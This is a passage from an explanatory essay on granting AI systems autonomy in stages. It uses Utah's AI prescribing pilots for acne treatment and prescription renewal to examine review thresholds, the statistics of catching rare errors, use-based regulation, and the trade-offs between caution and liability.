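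These ratings are opinions about risk, not records of harm. Six human experts agreed with 92.6% of the ratings they checked, but they saw the models' scores and reasons first, which tends to make reviewers defer. The ratings also come from a single point in time, so they can't show that attacks will remain a problem as models improve. That claim rests on reasoning, which is plausible because attackers get better models too.

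### Staged release in Utah

An AI system can also gain autonomy in stages as evidence comes in. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah without a doctor writing the prescription. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians must approve the AI's choice for each of the first 100 patients before a pharmacy receives it. The AI then prescribes directly to the next 400, and physicians review those cases weekly. After that, they review only a monthly sample of at least 10%.

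The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage of the pilot. However long that stage lasts, the pilot advances only if the AI agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", which are patients it must not treat, such as those who are pregnant or under 18. A severe adverse event sends the pilot back to full review.

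A hundred patients is too few to detect rare problems. If none of them gets an unsafe prescription, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without an unsafe prescription, the upper limit is 0.6%. Suppose 1% of patients should trigger a hard stop that the AI misses. It would have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without a miss, but less than a 1% chance of getting through all 500. The second stage would almost certainly expose the fault, but only after some patients had received an unsafe prescription.

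The 95% requirement is a better test, because disagreements are common enough to count. If each patient counts as one case, an AI that physicians would agree with 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. At 92%, the chance is 18%. But reviewers who miss errors raise the agreement rate. If they notice half the errors of an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, they will agree with it 95% of the time. Using two physicians helps if they don't both miss the same errors.

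Monthly samples are good at detecting large changes. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, the physician should find about five errors in the next sample instead of one. An unsafe prescription that occurs once in 1,000 is much harder to find. The physician would have a 10% chance of catching the first one, and about a 30% chance of catching none in a year.

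The limits on what Nolla's AI can prescribe probably protect patients more than these counts do. It can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could be stronger evidence about rare errors than the first 500 patients, depending on how closely the cases resembled real ones and who graded them.

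An earlier Utah pilot uses Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written, and doctors still review every renewal. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. The AI was therefore less cautious than the doctor in about 6% of all cases and more cautious in about 9%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

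The state has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. The company could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so good results in one group can't qualify another. Even with no failures in its 250 prescriptions, a group could still have a failure rate as high as 1.2%.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, worries about "scope creep", in which a company changes its tool after approval with much less scrutiny. This is a particular danger in a staged release because the evidence from early stages may come from an older version of the product.

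### Duties tied to intended use

Utah's permission covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes state rules only for the service in the company's proposal. Ordinary law still applies to everything else about the product, and patients can still sue.

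Many other laws attach duties to a use rather than to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A system for screening job applicants is high-risk, while one that uses the same model to write advertisements generally isn't. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and show that the system complies before selling it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

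American medical device law works similarly. With some exceptions, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and regulators judge that intent from the maker's claims. A general chatbot and a diagnostic app that run on the same model could therefore face different rules. Utah can't waive the federal rules (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

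Regulating uneven systems by use makes sense because a model can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. However, customers don't always keep to the intended use. The AI Act partly deals with this by giving customers the provider's duties if they repurpose an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Criminals will ignore the intended use, so these rules do more to prevent accidents caused by a model's weaknesses than deliberate misuse of its strengths.

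### The case against task-by-task permission

The most obvious objection is that every extra task type needs its own test cases, reviewers and retests, and a model may be out of date before a firm has finished testing it. More categories can also make the rules harder to follow. Zheng and colleagues kept to five levels partly because they expect people to ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. If an agent asks for approval under dozens of different rules, its users will start clicking "yes" out of habit.

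Another objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. Chawla and colleagues did not weight their risk categories because they had no good way to check the weights. A firm that multiplies four guesses has the same problem, but it often needs only a rough answer. In the invoice example, three task types were enough, and the decision to review bank details stayed the same across a twentyfold range of error rates. When a plausible change in the inputs would reverse a decision, the firm should gather more evidence or choose the option that is easier to undo.

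Caution also has drawbacks. Reviewing every routine invoice would cost the import firm £45,000 a year to prevent about £2,700 of losses. In medicine, delay can leave people untreated. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus any medicine, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300. These are good reasons to run a trial, but they don't establish that patients benefit. In an early update on the other pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because the state planned to measure most of the benefits later.

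Chawla and colleagues think fixed rules may do more harm than good when risks are uneven and change quickly, and would rely more on legal liability. A company that has to pay for its errors has a reason to look for its product's weaknesses, and it usually knows the product better than a regulator does. Liability works best when victims can prove what went wrong and the company can afford to pay. Utah uses liability alongside permission, requiring companies in its prescribing pilots to carry insurance or set money aside for claims. Compensation may be enough for a wrongly paid invoice, but it is a much poorer remedy for a patient's permanent injury, so the state still has reason to keep the riskiest drugs off the list of those permitted.
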